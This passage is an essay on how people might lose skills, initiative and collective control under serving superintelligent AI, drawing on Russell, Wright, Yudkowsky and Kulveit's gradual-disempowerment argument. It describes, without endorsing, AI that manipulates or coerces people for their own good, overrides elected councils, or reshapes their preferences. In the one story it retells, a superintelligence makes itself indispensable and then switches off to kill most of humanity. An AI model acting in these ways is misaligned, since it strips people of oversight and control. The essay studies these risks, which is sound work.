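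Stronger AI may also erode skills more than these studies found. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o as their chatbot, and some of the programmers spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute task writing questions for it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which do the work with little instruction. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

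How much the loss of a skill matters also depends on what the skill was for. Today a programmer who can't find errors in code can't supervise the AI that wrote it. Under full automation, nobody would need that programmer's work, and a machine could check the code. The loss would then matter mainly for the programmer's own satisfaction and for people's ability to understand and overrule the machines that serve them. Nobody has yet run a trial that measures that ability directly.

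### What an early warning would measure

The Wall-E scenario would develop slowly, and small studies can't detect slow changes. A rough rule for comparing two groups is

n = 16/d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations and n is the number of people each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 26 people in each group, Shen and Tamkin could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.8 or more. Suppose daily use of AI lowered some ability by 0.02 standard deviations a year. After 25 years the loss would be half a standard deviation, which is large. A study would need 40,000 people in each group to detect it after one year, but only 1,600 after five. Patience is therefore much cheaper than size.

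According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of how people use AI contain millions of observations but don't show what anyone learned, while most experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Software built for teaching routinely records both use and learning, but ordinary chatbots aren't set up to do so.

A study that could give early warning would follow the same people for years and test them without AI. It would have to cover more than school subjects, since people could lose initiative while still being able to do arithmetic. Researchers could plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many people notice, or give people a free afternoon or a small budget with no suggestions and see whether they start anything. Asking people how they are doing wouldn't be enough, because the Turkish pupils misjudged their own learning,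 and retirees can be content while their memory declines.

The most informative measure might be how long people take to relearn a skill. Two doctors may both miss a fifth of the growths they once found, but if one recovers after a week of practice and the other needs a year, only the second is close to losing the skill for practical purposes. None of the main trials here measured this, though adding a few more sessions without AI would have been easy.

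To detect decline across generations, researchers would give each new group of 20-year-olds the same tests, and count how many people in a country could still do each essential job unaided and how many could teach it. Institutions need testing too. A water company could run for a day under supervision with its AI switched off, and a town council could try to work out the cost of an alternative budget by itself. If the exercise took twice as long each year, the institution would be losing control even if it ran smoothly on ordinary days.

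Such a study would also have to begin soon, while there are still people to compare AI users with. In ten years the only adults living without AI may be groups like the Amish, who differ from everyone else in many other ways. Testing people's unaided abilities now would at least give later researchers a baseline.

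## Whether a serving superintelligence would let people wither

Liu and colleagues found that people who had asked a chatbot for hints later did better without it than people who had asked for answers. A superintelligence would know this. If it served people's interests, and withering was bad for them, it ought to notice the decline and give them hints instead of answers. The Wall-E scenario therefore seems to contradict itself, because the machine can meet every need but overlooks the need to stay capable.

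The contradiction disappears if the AI serves people in some narrower sense, such as doing whatever they ask, keeping them feeling content, or working for a company that sells them convenience.

### Russell's answer

Stuart Russell, who compared enfeebled people to cruise-ship passengers, gives the optimistic answer in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He objects to the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective that it pursues whatever else happens. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them mainly from how people behave.

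In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says these principles already rule out enfeeblement, because in the long run people don't want to lose their abilities and autonomy. A properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn.

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them. Suppose a robot could take over a man's vegetable garden. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that he would be glad, a gain of 10 units for him, and a 40 per cent chance that he would hate it, a loss of 10. If the robot starts digging without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and he answers correctly, it digs only when he would be glad, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a similar result, that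 a machine unsure of what people want generally has a reason to let them switch it off.

That reason depends on people judging well. If the gardener gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of asking is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth 5 when he is wrong one time in ten, which is still better than not asking. If he does no better than chance, asking is worth 1, and the robot serves him better by ignoring him. So if people let their judgment fade, the machine would also have less reason to consult them. A machine that foresaw this might help people keep their judgment, since it needs good answers. But it would need their answers less as it learned their preferences.

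### Wanting one thing now and another later

A machine that learns from behaviour has a harder problem when people's choices conflict with their own plans. Suppose a man wants to speak Italian with his grandmother. An evening's practice takes 10 units of effort and later brings him 15 units of satisfaction. Like many people, he gives anything in the future only half its weight. If someone asks him in January whether he wants to practise one evening in March, he counts the effort as 5 and the satisfaction as 7.5, so he says yes. When the evening comes, he counts the effort as 10 and the satisfaction still as 7.5, so he asks his AI to translate for him. He does the same every evening and never learns Italian.

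Russell doesn't think a machine should take such choices at face value. A chess player who makes a losing move doesn't want to lose, so a machine has to allow for human mistakes. In the Italian case, though, it has to decide which of the man's answers is the mistake. He may be lazy in the evenings, or he may have been too optimistic in January and discovered in March that he doesn't much like Italian.

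After some years the conflict may disappear. If the man gets used to translation and the satisfaction from practising falls to 8 units, it counts as only 4 against 5 even when he plans months ahead. He then always prefers translation, and has no preference for learning left for the machine to protect. Russell calls this the plasticity of preferences. He asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two, and warns that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

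The optimistic answer has a serious gap, because it relies on people wanting to be capable, and they might not. The passengers on the Axiom in WALL-E seem content, and a machine that consulted only their present wishes would bring them another drink. Russell told 80,000 Hours that curiosity comes from thousands of years of culture and isn't natural. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to, and thinks the habit could decay very rapidly once they don't. Children who grew up without that habit might never form the wish to be capable that is supposed to restrain the machine.

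### Servant, guardian and restrained helper

An obedient superintelligence does what people ask when they ask it. If a man asks it to translate for him every evening, it does. It doesn't boss him about, but it also does nothing about his failure to learn the language, and its makers have a commercial reason to keep it that way.

A guardian acts on people's lasting interests even when they object. In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) thinks Russell's machine could become one. In her example, a woman knows she needs a medical treatment but refuses it because she fears the pain. A machine that tries to satisfy her preferences over her whole life might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly objected to manipulation, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. Wright, who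 follows Immanuel Kant, wants a machine that first respects the woman's refusal and then helps her overcome her fear.

Russell can reply that his machine would count her wish to decide for herself, and he says it should intervene only as far as human autonomy allows. But on his account her wish is one preference among many, so a large enough medical benefit could outweigh it. Wright holds that the choice belongs to the woman, however large the benefit.

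Refusing to help someone is a milder form of guardianship than coercing them. A robot that won't tie someone's laces leaves that person free to buy slip-on shoes. The difference shrinks if every machine also refuses to make slip-on shoes and no human shoemakers are left.

The comparison with parents also breaks down over time. Parents stop tying a child's laces because the child will one day need to do it alone, and their authority ends when the child grows up. Under full automation nobody would need to tie their own laces, and the gap between people and a superintelligence would probably widen every year. Its guardianship would therefore never end, and it might believe, like the robots in *With Folded Hands*, that it was protecting people.

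A restrained helper leaves some matters to people, under rules they set in advance and can change. In January the man could tell his AI to stop translating his grandmother's calls and to resume only after a week's notice. Whenever he thought about giving notice, the effort and the reward would both lie in the future, so he would keep the rule, and learn Italian, unless he had really changed his mind.

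Restraint is harder to justify when it would harm people other than those making the decision. Suppose a town council reserves road planning for itself and chooses a layout that the AI knows will cause three more deaths a year. If the AI overrules the council, people control only the decisions that don't matter much. If it doesn't, three more people die each year so that the councillors can stay in charge. The AI could warn the council and show its reasoning, and a sensible council would usually listen. But a council that always followed the AI's advice would have no more real control than one that passes the AI's budget unchanged every year.

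Restrained AIs would also have to compete with indulgent ones. Russell thinks machines may "volunteer to stand back" so that humanity has to exert itself. But exertion is tiring, he writes, and short-sighted people may build AI that is a little more helpful than it would otherwise choose to be. He calls this a very slippery slope. By his account, a well-designed machine doesn't guarantee that people will keep exerting themselves, because they can replace it.

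### The minor characters of the Culture

The Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, is the best-known picture of people living well under kind superintelligences. These superintelligences, called Minds, run the ships and cities and give everyone whatever they ask for. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes citizens who are beautiful, healthy and free, and who live for about 400 years. The one desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless". It meets that desire through Contact, an organisation that helps less advanced civilisations.

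Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks the Minds have replaced humans as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four human children have little effect on the outcome. He argues that good works can't give the Culture's people a purpose if a Mind could do the same works better and faster. Yudkowsky concludes that either the superintelligences should stay off the humans' playing field or the humans should have a different emotional make-up, without the need to be needed. He would prefer that people gradually become more intelligent and then decide for themselves what other minds to create.

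The essay *The Culture novels as a dystopia* takes the complaint further. The Minds could build artificial bodies that would do better than the human agents the Culture sends on dangerous missions, so the essay calls the missions a sham and the humans closer to pets than to independent agents.

These citizens have not withered as the Axiom's passengers have. They stay fit and keep plenty of initiative, and mainly lose control over collective decisions. Most people today aren't main characters either, since few of them steer history, and many don't mind. But the people who do steer it are human, and others can argue with them, vote them out or take their place. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore stronger as a point about humanity as a whole than about a citizen who never wanted to run anything.

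A reader of the essay defends the Minds, arguing that human societies have often collapsed because somebody wanted power, and that people need something like the Minds to protect them. *The Culture*, an encyclopedia article on the novels, quotes a commentator who accepts that this arrangement puts power beyond corruption but points out that it also puts power beyond human control. If the Minds were wrong about what was good for people, no one could correct them.

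Another reader points out that Yudkowsky's remedy also has a problem. If people could grow into Minds, some of the billions of people would want to do so as fast as possible, and the first to succeed would overshadow everyone else. Somebody would have to limit how fast people could grow, and only a superintelligence could enforce that limit against another one.

### How influence could drain away

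All this assumes a single AI whose job is to look after people. In practice, many AIs would work for many companies, governments and individuals, and each could serve its user perfectly while people as a whole lost control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI disobeying or seeking power.

Voting, strikes and boycotts push institutions to serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter more. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws voluntarily. A state that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

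AI could remove these needs one at a time. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages as labour's share of income shrinks. Machines could do the work of police and soldiers, and might detect a protest before it began. AI could draft and interpret laws until citizens needed AI to understand them. People could still vote, but the state would lose less by ignoring them.

Competition would push institutions in this direction even if their leaders disliked it. Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One lets AI run its economy and grows by 8 per cent a year, while the other insists on human approval at every stage and grows by 4 per cent. After 18 years the first country is about twice as rich and can spend twice as much on its army at the same tax rate. Voters in the second country may then drop the requirement for human approval. Companies face the same pressure over much shorter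 periods.

People also can't rely on one institution to rescue them from another. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If a government taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but become dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

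They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps much richer than now, but have little influence. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them, or because supply chains that served human customers are no longer profitable. The milder outcome is very close to the Wall-E scenario. People would easily wither in it, since schools and employers would also have less reason to train them.

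The main evidence from existing states is suggestive but limited. It comes from oil-rich governments, such as those in the Gulf, that live on rents and answer less to their citizens. Norway also has a lot of oil but has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil and because it still taxes its people heavily. Norwegians also still do nearly all of Norway's work, so we can't infer from their example what would happen if they didn't.

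### Law, ownership and votes without labour

People who don't work can still have power. Pensioners have great influence in many democracies because they vote. Courts protect the property of people too ill to work, and shareholders control companies without working for them. If rights of this kind can survive without labour, the argument from need is too strong.

Votes count because officials carry out the result. Pensioners can rely on this partly because the officials have parents, expect to grow old and might refuse to cancel an election. Machines would have no such loyalties of their own, but designers could build an AI police force that refused unlawful orders more reliably than people do. This is probably the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it works only if someone requires such a design before machines replace the officers and nobody can secretly change it afterwards.

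Ownership gives people an income without work, but their influence can still shrink. Suppose citizens own half of all the machines and AI-run companies own the other half, and both halves earn 10 per cent a year. Citizens spend all their earnings, and the companies reinvest all of theirs. After 10 years the citizens own 28 per cent of the machines, and after 25 years about 8 per cent, though their income hasn't fallen. They could prevent this by saving, but a household that needs its dividends for food can't save much. Kulveit and colleagues also cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners control what they own only if they understand it well enough to replace a bad manager.

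AI-run companies would want courts and secure contracts for dealing with one another, and might hesitate to seize people's property for fear of losing their own. But many legal systems have protected one group's property while taking another's. Even if a court upholds someone's title to a house, the price of electricity can rise beyond what they can pay.

The replies show that people could keep influence after their labour loses its value, but only through arrangements that somebody deliberately sets up and maintains. People are in the best position to do this while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think it is still possible to intervene, but they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan.

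### Whether being served without power can last

Suppose people do gradually lose their influence but the machines go on serving them. If the economy were a thousand times larger than today's, giving everyone today's average standard of living would take 0.1 per cent of output, so even a slight wish to look after people might be enough to keep them comfortable. Their comfort would be most at risk where it depends on things that don't grow with the economy, such as land.

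How long the AI's care lasted would depend first on who controlled the AI. If a few owners did, everyone's comfort would depend on their goodwill, and later on that of their heirs or successors. Control by an elected government would be safer for as long as elections had a real effect. If no human controlled the AI, people would depend on its goals staying the same through every upgrade and replacement.

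People without power couldn't do much to keep those goals in place. A commenter called conscious bob, replying to Yudkowsky, notes that the Culture's enemies in Banks's novel *Consider Phlebas* predict the Minds will one day notice how wasteful and inefficient the humans are. Comparative advantage didn't protect horses, though another reader of Yudkowsky's essay expects it to protect people. If it failed for people too, they would be safe only while the machine valued them for their own sake, and nobody could restore that value if it faded.

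A superintelligence could also stop serving people. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, Stock imagines one that wants to be rid of humanity and has no need to fight. It spends 100 years making itself indispensable by running the power, water, transport and food supply and becoming people's teachers and friends. Then it switches itself off without warning. Within months 95 per cent of people are dead, and the survivors have no seeds, tools or knowledge of farming. The superintelligence later starts up again with its machines intact.

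Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, and there is little reason to expect this particular plot. The danger he describes doesn't need a plot, though, since an accident that stopped the machine would have the same effect on people who had forgotten how to live without it. If the chance of its stopping for good is p in any year, the chance that it is still running after n years is

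(1 − p)ⁿ

A machine with a one in a thousand chance of failing each year has only about an even chance of lasting the 700 years that people spend in space in *WALL-E*. If the yearly chance is one in 100 million, which is roughly the highest risk of extinction that Russell says people should accept, its chance of failing in that time is about 7 in a million. He told the journalist Damian Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that living with AI more powerful than ourselves is like putting the whole world on a plane that never lands, has to work perfectly for ever and has never been tested.

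If the AI failed, people who could restart the water and grow food might get through a few hard years, just as trained residents of a Mars town might survive by running its air plant by hand.

### Safeguards

Each of the usual proposals protects people from some of the losses that make up withering and leaves them open to others.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
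| Reserved human decisions | Collective control, and understanding if people have time to think | Physical condition, everyday skills |
| Required practice | Practical skill and some understanding | Initiative, collective control |
| Limits on assistance | Initiative and skill | Collective control |
| Broad ownership | Income, and some collective control | Every personal ability |
| Communities free to choose less automation | All five, for their members | Everyone else |

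**Reserved human decisions** work only if people can refuse what the machine proposes, unlike the judge who signs 40 drafted judgments a day. They also must not put a country at such a disadvantage that competition forces it to give them up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI may own, but warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. That is a reason to reserve only a few slow and important decisions, such as who may change the AI's instructions, who may switch it off, and how to divide what it produces. A country could spend a year arguing about one of these without falling far behind its rivals, but it would fall behind quickly if it required human approval for every planning application and insurance claim.

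**Required practice** has worked for airline pilots, but a law could not sensibly make everyone practise everything. The strongest candidates for required practice are the skills people would need if the AI stopped and those they need to question it while it runs. A country could train people to run power, water and farms by hand, much as it trains army reservists.

**Limits on assistance** come closest to what Russell has in mind. A limit that people set for themselves, like the man's rule about his grandmother's calls, involves no guardian, but the people who most need one may be the least likely to set it. A legal limit for all AI companies would stop indulgent machines from winning every customer, but it would also override adults who just want the translation. A reasonable compromise might be stricter limits for children, who are still forming their abilities and preferences, and voluntary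 ones for adults. None of these limits would give anyone a say in how the machines were run.

**Broad ownership** has support across American politics. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* reports that the populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both endorsed plans to partly nationalise AI companies. Compact welcomes such plans but argues that even Bannon and Sanders haven't reckoned with how far AI could change human life. That criticism is fair if the worry is withering. The Axiom's passengers would still have been unable to walk far if they had all owned equal shares of Buy n Large. Ownership would help with control if the shares carried votes that people used, and if enough of the income were reinvested in more shares to stop their stake from shrinking.

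**Communities free to choose less automation** could preserve every ability at once, as the Amish preserve many. Their members could also teach these abilities to everyone else and show them what they had given up. But these communities would need land, and protection from neighbours who had become far richer and stronger by automating everything. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about countries. If some limit AI to protect human influence and others don't, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. A community could then refuse automation only as long as those powers allowed it, so its freedom would depend on whether people elsewhere had kept control of their machines.
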